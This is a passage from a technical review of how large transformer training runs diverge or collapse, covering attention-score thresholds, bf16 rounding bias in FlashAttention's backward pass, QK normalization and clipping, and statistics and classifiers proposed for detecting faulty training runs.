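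The thresholds describe settings rather than single runs. Among the high-learning-rate settings, all the runs that diverged had scores above 4,000, but some stable runs did too. Chance plays a large part in which runs fail. In one example with 15% noise, two of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model diverged, though the runs differed only in their random seed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often stable runs crossed the threshold, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate. The results also don't give a lead time, and the measurement would have given no warning for a run that diverged at step 1,000.

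The threshold for high learning rates is also lower than the 10,000 that Wortsman and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to their earlier measurement, at step 1,000 instead of 2,000, and their shorter warmup. A single threshold for the whole run would not account for this dependence on the step.

### Healthy heads above the threshold

Some heads have very large scores even in a model that works well. *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) measured every head of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, on 24 prompts. The largest score was about 4,800, and 26 to 28 heads exceeded 100. These heads were attention sinks, and their high scores came from the constant terms that the model adds to its queries and keys. Clipping the scores at 100 would have weakened heads that were working as intended.

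Das and colleagues then fine-tuned the model with several optimizers. The largest score stayed within 1% of its original value, so by this measure nothing was going wrong. The table compares the levels across studies.

| Setting | Maximum score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping in Kimi K2 | 30 and 100 | Thresholds for correction |
| 10-million-parameter model with forced scores | About 1,000 | Loss starts to get worse |
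| Clipping in the driving model | 1,000 | Threshold for correction |
| Noisy data, step 1,000 | About 1,800 | Some runs diverge above this |
| High learning rate, step 1,000 | About 4,000 | Some runs diverge above this |
| Finished Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 4,800 | Healthy model |
| High learning rate, step 2,000 | About 10,000 | All runs above this diverged |

To avoid clipping the sinks, Das and colleagues gave each head its own threshold, 10% above its largest score in the first ten steps. They tested this with Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in all directions, and with their own variant, Muon-RT. These are the accuracies in percent on two fine-tuning tasks:

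| Optimizer | Tool use, no clipping | Tool use, clipping | Science, no clipping | Science, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon with momentum | 66.9 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| Muon without momentum | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Muon-RT | 74.2 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 70.6 |

Clipping helped Muon without momentum but made little difference with momentum. It lowered Muon-RT's tool-use score by eight points, or by about five when both runs used the same learning rate. It is unclear why clipping helped at all, since the attention scores were not growing.

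Clipping damages Muon-RT because it changes the model's weights but not the teacher's. In this type of fine-tuning, the model learns to match a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's own past weights. Muon-RT uses the difference between teacher and model as a record of recent progress, and continues partly in that direction. After clipping, that difference includes a jump that didn't come from learning.

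The tool-use run had only eight corrections, each to a single head. Das and colleagues calculated that shrinking one head's queries by 10% creates a difference of 1.9% of the matrix norm, compared with only 0.1 to 0.3% from learning. The optimizer treats this as a trend and keeps shrinking the head for more than 200 steps. Clipping the teacher as well removed the jump but raised tool-use accuracy only to 67.3%.

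Most optimizers don't use a teacher in this way, so this isn't a general case against clipping. But momentum and Adam's running averages also carry information from one step to the next, and an automatic correction that looks harmless by itself can interact with that information.

### Limiting growth instead of correcting it

QK normalization fixes the lengths of queries and keys, which caps their scores. If each has 128 entries with a root mean square of 1, no score can exceed √128, or about 11.3. Most versions also multiply each entry by a learned scale. If these scales reach about 3 for both queries and keys, scores of 100 are possible again.

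*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* describes such growth in a model with another set of learned factors that multiply the scores directly. Adding QK normalization made training more stable, but the factors kept growing, and the scales in the normalization could compound the growth. The developers then applied weight decay to the factors. They also note that these factors may grow in a stable run because some heads benefit from concentrating on a few relevant rows of the table.

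In a model with QK normalization, the learned scales are therefore worth logging alongside the scores. Logging them takes almost no computation because they are ordinary parameters. The faulty attention code in *OPEN-1B*, described earlier, showed up as a steady rise in this kind of scale.

Normalization can also prevent divergence without fixing its cause. In the noisy-data experiments, it prevented every divergence, even with 70% noise, but more noise still made the stable models worse at predicting clean text. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the data first. An engineer who relied on the attention score to reveal bad data would lose that signal by normalizing.

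Anson and Aitchison propose limiting how fast the scores change instead of how large they are. One training step changes the queries Q by ΔQ and the keys K by ΔK, so the scores change by approximately

(Q ΔKᵀ + ΔQ Kᵀ)/√d

where *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. Long keys amplify every change to the queries, and long queries amplify every change to the keys. Their method, QuacK, therefore divides the learning rate of a head's query matrix by the growth in the norm of its key matrix since the start of training, and vice versa. If the key matrix has doubled in norm, the query matrix learns half as fast.

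QuacK remained stable at the learning rate where clipping failed. With standard attention, its loss was slightly higher than that of QK normalization, but training was about 10% faster. With MLA, it had the lowest loss of the methods the paper considered practical for MLA. It also kept the maximum attention score under control without measuring it, so it needs no special attention code. The evidence comes from one model design and runs of only 5,000 steps.

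Qi and colleagues apply a related limit to all weight matrices. They reduce the learning rate whenever a step could increase a matrix's spectral norm by more than a small fraction, such as 0.5%. At that limit, the norm takes at least 139 steps to double. Without warmup, a vision transformer crashed under ordinary training but reached 80.58% accuracy with this rule, compared with 80.22% for ordinary training with warmup. A small GPT model trained with the rule and no warmup ended with a loss of 2.840, compared with 2.848 for the standard method.

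## Compatibilities in low-precision training: a rounding error that ends in collapse

FlashAttention already computes the compatibilities and then discards them, so engineers can get the compatibility matrix without adding any mathematics to the training software. A small rounding error in the same calculation can make a training run collapse thousands of steps later. This failure is therefore a good test of what engineers could learn from monitoring the matrix, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed.

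### What the backward pass computes and discards

FlashAttention saves memory by working on blocks of queries, keys and values small enough for the processor's fast on-chip memory. When backpropagation reaches a head, the software recomputes the attention weights one block at a time. The original paper, *FlashAttention* (2022), obtains the score gradients in three steps:

1. Take the dot product of each query's upstream gradient and each position's value. The paper writes the resulting matrix as dP. Its entries are the compatibilities, uᵢ · vⱼ.
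2. Compute one number per query, D, the attention-weighted mean of that query's row of dP. This is the mean compatibility b̄ᵢ.
3. Subtract D from each entry of the row and multiply by the attention weight. This gives the score gradient αᵢⱼ(bᵢⱼ − b̄ᵢ) derived earlier.

The second step uses a shortcut because a whole row of compatibilities may not fit on the chip. Every term in the row contains the same uᵢ, so the weighted mean equals uᵢ · oᵢ, the dot product of the upstream gradient and the head's output. The two calculations give the same number in exact arithmetic but can differ when values are rounded.

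Storing the matrix would take a lot of memory. At 4,096 tokens, it has 16.8 million entries per head. With 1,024 heads and two bytes per entry, the matrices for one sequence take up about 34 GB, or about 17 GB without the masked half. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) gives the main memory of an A100, a common training processor, as 40 to 80 GB. A batch of half a million tokens contains 128 such sequences, and their full matrices would take up 4.4 terabytes at every step.

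The means are far smaller, about 17 MB per sequence at four bytes each. Dao's version of the algorithm already writes them to main memory for use in the rest of the backward pass. *FlashBoB* (2026), a method for differentiating that backward pass, reuses the saved means and also never writes a full matrix to main memory.

Some summaries of the matrix can also be computed without forming it. The dot product of a value and its gradient, vⱼ · ∂L/∂vⱼ, equals Σᵢ αᵢⱼbᵢⱼ, the attention-weighted sum of that position's compatibilities. With its sign reversed, this sum is the earlier estimate of the effect of zeroing a value, summed over queries. It is closer to the definition of a dead value than a column sum is. An engineer who needs individual entries could recompute them for one head and one sequence, which takes only 34 MB.

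### A rounding error in the mean

For more than two years, users of nanoGPT, a small open-source training program, had reported that GPT-2 models using FlashAttention in bfloat16 (bf16) could train normally for thousands of steps and then suddenly fail. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the problem in a 12-layer model. They recorded the exact batches from one failing run and reused them, so that later differences could not come from the data. Then they changed one part of the calculation at a time, using the Spectral Alignment statistic to identify failing versions quickly.

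| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Process the whole sequence as one block | Fails |
| Use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | Fails |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | Stable |
| Compute the mean from the compatibilities, not from the output | Stable |
| Compute the head's output in 32 bits | Stable |
| Do so only for six heads with unusually large query matrices | Stable |

The fourth row matters most for monitoring. The compatibilities were accurate enough to train on, but the shortcut of computing their mean from the rounded output gave a value that harmed training.

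The worked row from the gradient analysis illustrates what a wrong mean does. Its correct mean was −0.1. Suppose rounding makes it −0.08:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Compatibility | −1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Correct score gradient | −0.45 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Score gradient with the wrong mean | −0.46 | 0.024 | 0.416 | −0.02 |

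An error εᵢ in the mean changes each score gradient only slightly, by −αᵢₖεᵢ, but the gradients no longer sum to zero. The query's gradient is then off by −εᵢ times the attention-weighted average of the keys, divided by √d. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a positive error pushes the query toward the average of the keys it already attends to.

The error then passes into the query matrix, which all positions share. Each position adds a matrix built from the average key vector and the head's input vector, multiplied by εᵢ. Qiu and Yao found that the average keys and the inputs were similar across tokens and training steps, so these matrices pointed in similar directions. They also found that the sum of the errors was consistently positive between steps 6,580 and 6,680. The errors therefore accumulated in a few directions of the query matrix instead of mostly cancelling, and the matrix's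 spectral norm grew until the loss exploded.

### Why the rounding favours one side

Rounding to the nearest number is usually unbiased, so the one-sided error needs an explanation. Softmax subtracts the largest score in the row before applying the exponential, to prevent overflow. The position with the largest score then gets an unnormalized weight of exactly 1, and if two positions tie for the largest score, each gets a weight of 1. The software adds the value vectors of the tied positions without scaling them down, together with many small contributions from other positions, and normalizes the total afterward.

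In Qiu and Yao's example, two negative entries add up to −4.703125, exactly halfway between the nearest bf16 numbers, −4.6875 and −4.71875. The small contributions bring the total to −4.70399, just past the halfway point, so it rounds to −4.71875. This adds an error of about −0.015. Without them, the usual rule for ties would have chosen −4.6875. When two large entries add up to a number that bf16 can represent, rounding drops only the small contributions, which causes a much smaller error in the other direction.

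In the affected parts of the output, most values were negative, so the errors made the output too negative. The upstream gradient was also negative there, so its product with these errors was positive, which gave the mean its positive error.

To test the explanation, for rows with tied maxima, Qiu and Yao changed the number that softmax subtracts from the scores so that no unnormalized weight equals 1. In exact arithmetic this leaves attention unchanged. The small GPT-2 model then trained without collapse for 600,000 steps with each of two optimizers, and a larger one for 100,000 steps.

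They also link the failure to attention sinks, whose high scores make weights of exactly 1 more likely. In their failing run, tied maxima became more frequent before the loss exploded. They call this a leading indicator, but a plot of one run doesn't show how often healthy runs have the same rise.

### The role of the accumulator

*One QK Channel, Many Sources* narrows the cause. As FlashAttention moves through the blocks of keys, it keeps a running total of the output and running softmax statistics (the largest score so far and the sum of the exponentials). Vendors' standard software keeps this accumulator in 32 bits. The researchers wrote a version that keeps it in bf16, and all six GPT-2 runs with it collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400. With a 32-bit accumulator, neither of two runs collapsed in 4,900 steps. Two runs with PyTorch's standard attention and two with FlashAttention-2 didn't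 collapse in that time either, although their inputs were still in bf16.

Those controls are short; Qiu and Yao's run had reached only step 6,680 and was still training. Stronger evidence comes from one run with a 32-bit accumulator, which was healthy when the researchers stopped it at step 103,400, whereas a matching run without this change collapsed at step 700. This form of collapse appears to require a bf16 accumulator, which vendor software avoids.

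Qiu and Yao's model failed even when it processed the whole sequence as one block, but the model in the later study did not collapse in 4,900 steps when it computed the full matrix at once. Rounding may explain the difference, because Qiu and Yao's calculation still rounded the unnormalized output to bf16.

Keeping either part of the accumulator in bf16 is enough to cause the failure. Two runs with only the running output in bf16 collapsed at steps 700 and 1,300, and two with only the softmax statistics in bf16 collapsed at steps 2,300 and 2,600. The saved output enters the backward pass only through the mean D, so errors in it corrupt the gradients of queries and keys but not those of values. Errors in the softmax statistics affect all three.

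### Faults elsewhere, the same runaway queries

The researchers next tested which part of the network needs the repair. At each step they ran the backward pass twice on the same batch, once with the faulty attention code and once with a 32-bit version, then replaced the faulty gradients with the 32-bit ones in only one part of the network. The table gives the number of runs that collapsed for each of four kinds of model. RoPE encodes positions by rotating queries and keys.

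| Part with clean gradients | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with RoPE | 350 million parameters | Llama-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Queries and keys | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The one uncollapsed run in the last row got stuck at a loss of 4.50, while the runs with clean query and key gradients ended between 3.23 and 3.88. Correcting the queries and keys was enough, though some of these runs were short, such as the corrected GPT-2 runs, which lasted 3,400 steps.

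This result alone isn't surprising, because the accumulator fault enters through attention. In a more important experiment, the researchers ran attention with standard software and a 32-bit accumulator, and instead introduced error by rounding the finished weight gradients of one part of the network to a four-bit format. When they rounded the gradients of the feed-forward layers or the value matrices, all four runs collapsed, and in each the spectral norm of the query matrix grew out of control first. With QK normalization, none of the four collapsed, although the rounding continued.

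The failure developed in the queries and keys, but the error had entered somewhere else. The paper's phrase for this is "fault source is not failure channel". An engineer who sees runaway query weights therefore can't conclude that the attention code is faulty.

The shape of the growth doesn't identify the source either. On a newer processor, the growth curves for a query-key fault and a feed-forward fault had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The directions in which the matrices grew were less alike, with overlaps of 0.40 and 0.32 in two pairs of runs, where 1 means identical directions. These directions might help distinguish sources, but nobody has tried this.

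The researchers expect that a fault after the last attention layer won't produce this pattern, because no queries or keys come after it. Runaway queries also don't always make the loss collapse when expected. When eight processors shared the training instead of two, the query norms reached 141 and 72, but the loss didn't collapse within 20,000 steps.

### Why a persistent sign matters more than size

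With the accumulator fault, the query matrix's gradient typically had a relative error of 73% in the early, healthy phase of training, compared with 1.6% for standard attention. To test whether the size of the error was the problem, the researchers calculated the exact error at each step, altered it and put it back into the backward pass.

| Injected error | Runs that collapsed | Step of collapse |
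|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 of 5 | 1,000–2,900 |
| Half as large | 3 of 3 | 1,600–2,000 |
| Shuffled among the sequences in a batch | 3 of 3 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Random sign for every entry | 0 of 4 | |
| One random sign per head at each step | 0 of 2 | |
| Random noise of the same size | 0 of 2 | |

An error with a stable sign was destructive even at half size, whereas full-size errors with random signs did no harm for at least 7,900 steps. An error of size 1 that keeps its sign for 1,000 steps adds up to 1,000, but if the sign is random at each step, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 32.

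The fifth row is especially informative because the researchers left the full structure of each head's error intact within each step and only prevented the error's sign from persisting from one step to the next.

They also refined Qiu and Yao's account of the bias. Injecting only the average error over each block of the calculation was harmless in two runs, but injecting each head's average error separately caused collapse in all six runs. A likely reason is that biases of opposite sign in different heads cancel in the overall average. The per-head average doesn't fully explain the collapse, because two runs still collapsed after they removed it.

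A monitor that measures one step at a time can't detect this difference. When the researchers scrambled the signs of an error from a failing run, its relative size stayed at 0.734, the same to three decimals. To compare steps, they divided the length of the accumulated error by the summed lengths of the individual errors, so a ratio of 1 would mean that every step pointed the same way. The ratio was 0.20 and 0.21 in two runs that later collapsed, about three times what random signs would give. In a run with scrambled signs, it was 0.03. Calculating this ratio requires an exact copy of the attention calculation for comparison, so it is a laboratory measurement and isn't practical as an alarm.

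### Removing the directions that grow

The experiments so far show that runaway queries accompany the collapse and that clean query and key gradients prevent it. The researchers also tested whether growth in particular directions makes the queries run away. At every step, they removed from each query and key matrix's update the three directions in which that matrix was already strongest, then scaled the rest up to the update's original length.

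None of the four runs collapsed within 15,900 steps, and the largest query norm stayed between 11 and 15. In a control where the researchers removed an equal amount from other directions, the norm grew to between 237 and 491 and two of four runs collapsed. The other two had a fault only in the query and key gradients, and when the researchers repeated that set-up with a longer schedule, four of four runs collapsed. Shrinking the whole update by the same amount didn't help either.

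There is therefore good evidence, at least in small models, that growth in the leading query and key directions causes the runaway. In practice, the query norm separates the runs poorly, even though this evidence makes it seem the obvious quantity to monitor.

### Which statistics separate failing runs from healthy ones

The spectral norm of the query matrix didn't reliably distinguish failing runs from healthy ones. One run, trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, collapsed though its norm never exceeded 10.9. Another, which used four-bit inputs for attention but accumulated in 32 bits, stayed healthy although its norm reached 39. Acceleration in the norm wasn't a reliable warning either, because the norm stayed almost flat before one RoPE run collapsed.

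Update coherence, which measures whether successive changes to the queries and keys point the same way, was no better. It was close to its maximum of 1 in both groups because ordinary learning also moves weights persistently in useful directions. So although the sign experiments explain why errors accumulate, persistence alone doesn't distinguish an error from learning.

The researchers therefore chose attention scores as the alarm. On four fixed sequences, they took each query's largest score, averaged these over all queries and heads in a layer, and used the highest layer average. This is lower than the single largest score from the previous section, so its threshold of 30 isn't comparable with thresholds of 1,800 or 4,000. They chose 30 because it fell between the values for healthy and failing GPT-2 runs, and they kept it for other models and faults.

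The warning time varied greatly:

| Fault | Threshold crossed | Untreated run collapsed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 accumulator, GPT-2, first seed | 650 | 1,200 | 550 |
| Same, second seed | 600 | 700 | 100 |
| Same, third seed | 650 | 850 | 200 |
| Same, fourth seed | 600 | 1,500 | 900 |
| bf16 accumulator, GPT-2 with RoPE | 6,150 | At least 1,500 steps later | At least 1,500 |
| Four-bit rounding of all weight gradients | 4,700 | 8,500 | 3,800 |

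The RoPE figure comes from a replay of a single failing run, whose training loss still looked normal at the crossing, at 3.47. The leads are slightly overstated, because a run counts as collapsed only once its loss rises 1.5 above its previous minimum and never recovers.

In the fast failures, the exact threshold hardly mattered. With the first seed, the statistic was 17.9 at step 600 and 306 at step 650, so thresholds of 20 and 100 would have triggered at the same reading. The frequency of readings mattered more, because checks every 250 steps would have missed the second run's warning, which came between steps 500 and 750.

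The alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. One run with no injected fault crossed the threshold and continued to step 9,900 without collapsing. This is reported for only one seed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### QK-Guard's matched runs

The researchers used this alarm to trigger QK-Guard, a permanent switch to QK normalization, and left the fault in place. They compared six pairs of RoPE runs, each with one guarded and one unguarded run. All six unguarded runs collapsed, between steps 7,400 and 13,900. The guard came on between steps 6,100 and 13,400, each time before the matching unguarded run collapsed, and all six guarded runs reached step 15,900.

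The guard also worked for a fault the researchers had not used to choose the threshold. When they rounded every weight gradient to four bits, two guarded runs ended with losses within 0.012 of runs that had used QK normalization from the beginning. In a longer test, three guarded runs reached step 59,900, while three unguarded ones collapsed by step 8,600.

The false alarm did no damage in the one case tested. The guarded run ended with a validation loss of 3.37, compared with 3.60 for the same run without the guard and 3.35 with normalization throughout. An unreliable warning is therefore more acceptable when it triggers QK-Guard than when it makes an engineer stop a training run. But always-on normalization did at least as well, so it is unclear why one would wait for an alarm.

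The researchers tried several responses, each starting from the same warning. Limiting the lengths of queries and keys, a method related to QK-Clip, rescued all four runs. Qiu and Yao's correction for tied maxima rescued none of them, although it had kept their own models stable when used from the start. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth didn't prevent divergence. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and reshuffling the data failed from both checkpoints the researchers tried, which they had saved after the trouble began.

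Another response was to cap the scores smoothly at 30, which rescued all four runs. The cap also shrinks the gradient that passes from very large scores back to the queries and keys. When the researchers kept the cap but removed this shrinking, all four runs collapsed, so limiting the scores in the forward pass was not enough by itself.

QK-Guard also changes what the query norm in the logs means once normalization comes on. In a guarded run with a feed-forward fault, the query norm kept rising after the rescue while the loss stayed healthy.

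### Monitoring the spectrum of query-key updates

Huang and colleagues use the accumulated change in the product of the query and key matrices, introduced earlier as an alternative to the four proposed statistics. They start from Qiu and Yao's error and split each step's contribution into a constant part and random noise. As in the sign experiments, the constant part adds up faster than the noise, so the total change should concentrate in a few directions.

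To measure this, they compare a model's weights with those from 500 steps earlier and calculate the singular values of the change, which give its strength in each direction. They turn the squared singular values into shares that sum to 1, then raise *e* to the entropy of these shares to get an effective number of directions. Four equal shares give 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

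Because they use the product of the two matrices, the harmless rescaling of queries and keys described earlier can't trigger an alarm.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 8 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. They injected a much cruder fault than ordinary bf16 rounding. In its strongest form, it reduced every entry of the head outputs and upstream gradients to a power of two, always toward zero, so that both 2.1 and 3.9 became 2. Even so, the loss kept falling until about step 19,000. At step 15,000, the statistics for the joint query, key and value matrices stood as follows, relative to a healthy run:

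| Statistic | Percentage of healthy value |
|---|---|
| Effective directions in the weights | 97 |
| Effective directions in the last 500 steps' change | 87 |
| Stable rank of the weights | 96 |
| Stable rank of the last 500 steps' change | 51 |
| Length of the last 500 steps' change | 104 |

The weights looked almost normal because they still consisted mostly of their initial values and earlier learning. The length of the change was also nearly normal, but its distribution over directions had clearly shifted.

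For weaker faults, the query-key product was more sensitive than the separate matrices. With one bit of each number's fraction left, the effective number of directions at step 35,000 was 25.8% lower than in the healthy run for the product and 16.6% lower for the separate matrices. The loss turned upward about 1,000 steps later. With two bits left, the shortfalls were 9.9% and 3.5%, and Huang and colleagues mark no upturn in the loss. The shift with two bits left could be an early warning of a later failure or a false alarm about a tolerable error.

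The method needs no change to the attention code. For matrices of size 2,000, one calculation took 1.5 seconds, or 30 milliseconds with a shortcut that avoids building the full product. With the shortcut, checking 1,024 heads would take about half a minute on one processor, which is short enough to run every few hundred steps.

This monitor needs the healthy comparison run mentioned earlier because a healthy model's updates can also be concentrated in a few directions. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* found an overlap in update coherence that suggests the same difficulty, though the two studies measure different things. The GPT-2 experiments also weaken the case for using the monitor as a diagnosis, because faults moved to the feed-forward or value gradients still ended in runaway queries. Huang and colleagues showed that the monitor responds more to an attention fault than to changes in the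 router's settings, but they didn't inject faults into those other gradients.

### Would a log of compatibilities have shown the fault?

Nobody has logged compatibilities during such a collapse, so any answer must be inferred from the equations and the experiments above. For the fault that Qiu and Yao studied, the raw compatibility matrix would probably have looked normal for a long time. Its entries depend on the upstream gradients and the values, while the rounding error was in the head's output and entered only through the mean. Training was stable when the software calculated the mean from the compatibilities, which suggests that the matrix contained no harmful error. It would have changed only after the damaged query weights had altered the model's behaviour.

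The advantage matrix would contain the error if the software calculated it with the faulty mean. But the error shifts every entry in a row by the same amount. In the worked example, the shift is 0.02 and the advantages range from −2.1 to 0.9, so nobody would notice it in a plot of the matrix.

A more promising check would compare the two ways of calculating the mean, uᵢ · oᵢ and Σⱼ αᵢⱼbᵢⱼ. Their difference should be zero, and in this failure it is the error. Because random differences are harmless, the software would have to sum the signed differences separately for each head over many steps. A steadily growing total would point to the faulty calculation without needing a healthy run for comparison. Recomputing a few sequences in each head would avoid storing the full matrices, though it might take many steps to distinguish a small bias from noise.

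This check would miss the faults that the researchers placed in feed-forward or value gradients. In those runs, the attention calculation used a 32-bit accumulator and the error entered after the backward pass, so the two means would agree apart from ordinary rounding. The check could also miss much of the fault that Huang and colleagues injected, because they truncated the upstream gradients as well, so both calculations could start from the same wrong numbers.

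## Detectors that combine many statistics

The proposed check on the mean compatibility would catch one rounding fault but miss faults that arise elsewhere in the network. One remedy is to log many statistics and train a classifier to recognize the pattern each kind of fault leaves. *DEFault++* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming mistakes that damage a transformer without causing an error message.

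Jahan and colleagues used seven small models with 66 to 125 million parameters. Four are encoders, which read a whole text at once, and three are decoders, which predict the next token. They fine-tuned the encoders on five classification tasks and the decoders on four collections of text. Some runs had no deliberate fault, and the others had exactly one. The faults come from catalogues of real bugs and fall into 12 categories with 45 root causes. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds and kept the faults that passed a statistical test for changed behaviour. One version of the paper has 3,739 labelled examples, each averaged over the seeds.

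### What the classifier measures

Six statistics describe the attention weights: their entropy, their effective rank, the similarity between heads, the share of heads that attend to more than one position, the attention that leaks to other texts in the batch, and the attention on padding (filler tokens that make the texts in a batch equally long). Decoders have a seventh, the attention to later tokens. The remaining statistics include the average attention score, how closely queries, keys and values point in the same direction, the sizes of gradients and weight updates, and the loss. An encoder has 48 measurements and a decoder has 51.

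The list does not include value norms or compatibilities. It includes column sums in a limited form, as the attention on padding, which is the sum of the padding positions' column sums divided by the number of queries. Unlike a general column sum, this statistic has a correct value of zero in every model, on every text and at every step, so it needs no healthy run for comparison. The same is true of attention to later tokens. When Jahan and colleagues reproduced two real masking bugs, one statistic exposed each bug and returned to zero once the bug was fixed.

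The software averages most of the attention statistics over the heads in a layer. It then summarizes them over groups of layers, each pass through the data, and the early, middle and final phases of training. This produces 1,600 numbers for an encoder and 1,705 for a decoder. Because these numbers include the final values and the trend over the whole run, the classifier can diagnose a run only after it ends. The averaging can also hide a problem in a single head. If the entropy of one head in a layer of 12 falls by 3, the layer's average falls by only 0.25.

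### How well it recognizes faults

The classifier first predicts whether a run is faulty, then the category of fault, then the root cause. A small network processes each group of statistics, and the groups exchange information along a graph of how the transformer's components feed into each other. For each test, Jahan and colleagues held out every run of certain model-task pairs, such as BERT on one dataset. The training data still included the same models on other tasks and the same types of fault, so the tests didn't measure how well the classifier handles a new type of fault or a much larger model.

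Given one faulty and one healthy run, the classifier gave the faulty one a higher suspicion score about 97% of the time for encoders and 96% for decoders. The table shows how well it identified the category. The F1 score combines the share of runs given a label that belonged to that category with the share of runs in the category that received the label. A perfect score is 1.

| Category | Example of a fault | Encoders | Decoders |
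|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Connection around a layer removed | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| Position | Position information omitted | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Masking | Mask inverted | 0.917 | 0.890 |
| Output | Prediction scores rescaled | 0.889 | 0.975 |
| Attention score | Division by √d omitted | 0.861 | 0.946 |
| Embedding | Some token vectors set to zero | 0.838 | 0.862 |
| Feed-forward | Neurons disabled | 0.836 | 0.718 |
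| Queries, keys, values | Projection frozen | 0.825 | 0.789 |
| Normalization | Learned scale set to zero | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| Attention software | Reduced precision | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| Attention variant | Only one effective head | 0.741 | 0.948 |
| Key-value cache | Outdated entries | – | 0.758 |

The category that includes reduced-precision attention, the kind of fault that caused the GPT-2 collapses, is among the hardest to recognize in both kinds of model. Faults in queries, keys and values were the hardest to trace to a root cause, with scores of 0.765 and 0.646, because several of them disturb the same measurements. Value norms might help distinguish some of these faults. For example, the classifier gives the same root-cause label to runs that start with all queries or all values set to zero. Zeroed values would have a norm of zero, while zeroed queries would make the attention uniform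 without changing the value norms.

Jahan and colleagues never removed the attention statistics alone, so how much they contribute to these results is unclear. Removing the exchange of information between groups lowered the average category score from 0.850 to 0.742 for encoders and from 0.868 to 0.788 for decoders. Jahan and colleagues also compared the classifier with an older one that uses only general training statistics. The older one ranked a faulty run above a healthy one 86% of the time for encoders and 90% for decoders. It also uses a different learning method, so the attention statistics may account for only part of the gap between the two classifiers.

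The classifier had more trouble with real bugs. Jahan and colleagues could reproduce 11 of 20 bugs reported in public software projects. The classifier detected eight of these and put all eight in the right category, but found the root cause of only four. One of the three it missed caused a crash before there was anything to measure.

Two of the detected bugs show why a combination of statistics can do more than a single one. In the first, a program loaded the query, key and value weights incorrectly. The clearest sign appeared in the attention scores, the next step of the computation, but the classifier still traced the bug back to the projections. In the second, a fine-tuning method trained additions to matrices that the model no longer used. The loss fell normally and the attention itself was fine, but certain weight updates were close to zero, which revealed the bug. An alarm for large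 attention scores could at most have detected the first bug, without locating it, and would have missed the second.

A detector that combines many statistics needs a library of labelled failures from comparable models. A laboratory can fine-tune a model of 100 million parameters thousands of times, but it can't fine-tune a model of 375 billion parameters that many times.

### A single ratio for key norms

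Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, proposes something much simpler, one number per head with the same threshold for every model. It compares the longest key in a text with the average:

μ = T · maxⱼ ‖kⱼ‖² / Σⱼ ‖kⱼ‖²

T is again the number of positions. In the example of "the cat sat", all three keys have length 2, so the ratio is 3 × 4/12 = 1. If the first key were twice as long, the ratio would be 3 × 16/(16 + 4 + 4) = 2. The ratio is highest when all the other keys are zero, where it equals T. In a long text where one key is c times as long as each of the others, the ratio is roughly c².

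Lee measured the ratio in 5,888 heads of 16 finished language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The mean was 1.5, 99.8% of the heads were at or below 5, and the highest value was 26, in one head of OPT-350m. Lee suggests 5 as the threshold for a warning during training. A single key about 2.2 times as long as the others would trigger this warning.

Lee chose the threshold by looking at finished models and leaves testing it on live runs to future work. The measurements therefore show how often the alarm would go off in working models, but not whether it would go off in failing ones. About five heads in the three GPT-2 models and ten in the two OPT models exceeded 5 on texts of 256 tokens, so an alarm for each head would be on permanently in some working models.

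Untrained models also have a ratio of about 1.5, because normalization gives the inputs similar lengths and a random key matrix mostly preserves them. This makes the ratio useful for an alarm, since it seems to start and finish training at the same level, whereas column sums need a new baseline once attention has reorganized early in training. But a head that has learned nothing can also have a normal ratio.

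A more serious problem is that the ratio does not depend on the queries or the directions of the keys. The next table shows how four changes to the "the cat sat" example affect the query at position 3.

| Change | Key-norm ratio | Largest score | Attention on position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| All keys 10 times longer | 1 | 20 | Over 99.99% |
| Query 10 times longer | 1 | 20 | Over 99.99% |
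| First key 3 times longer | 2.45 | 6 | 99% |
| First key 3 times longer and reversed | 2.45 | 1 | 0.07% |

The second and third rows are the worrying ones, because long queries and keys caused the very large scores in the diverging runs described earlier, yet the ratio doesn't change if all the keys lengthen together. The last row shows the opposite error, a raised ratio at a position that gets almost no attention.

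One of Lee's examples shows this blind spot in a real model. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's score is on average about 6.1 above the mean of its row, which makes it a strong attention sink. If all the other positions in a 256-token text had equal scores, the last query would give the first token about 64% of its attention. But the average ratio in the LLaMA models was 1.49, and no head exceeded 5. Lee suggests that the ratio can reveal attention collapsing onto fixed positions. It can do so only when the collapse comes from one unusually long key, so it misses collapse caused by many queries aligning with a key of ordinary length.

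QK normalization would make the ratio even less informative, since it gives all keys nearly the same length. The ratio looks like a poor substitute for the largest attention score, but it takes very little computation and might still catch a fault that damages a few keys.

### A healthy run that learned the wrong thing

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) describe a training run in which every statistic looks normal. They trained an OPT model with 125 million parameters on 100 million words. At intervals over 30,800 steps, they tested it on BLiMP, which has 67 classes of sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model should assign it the higher probability.

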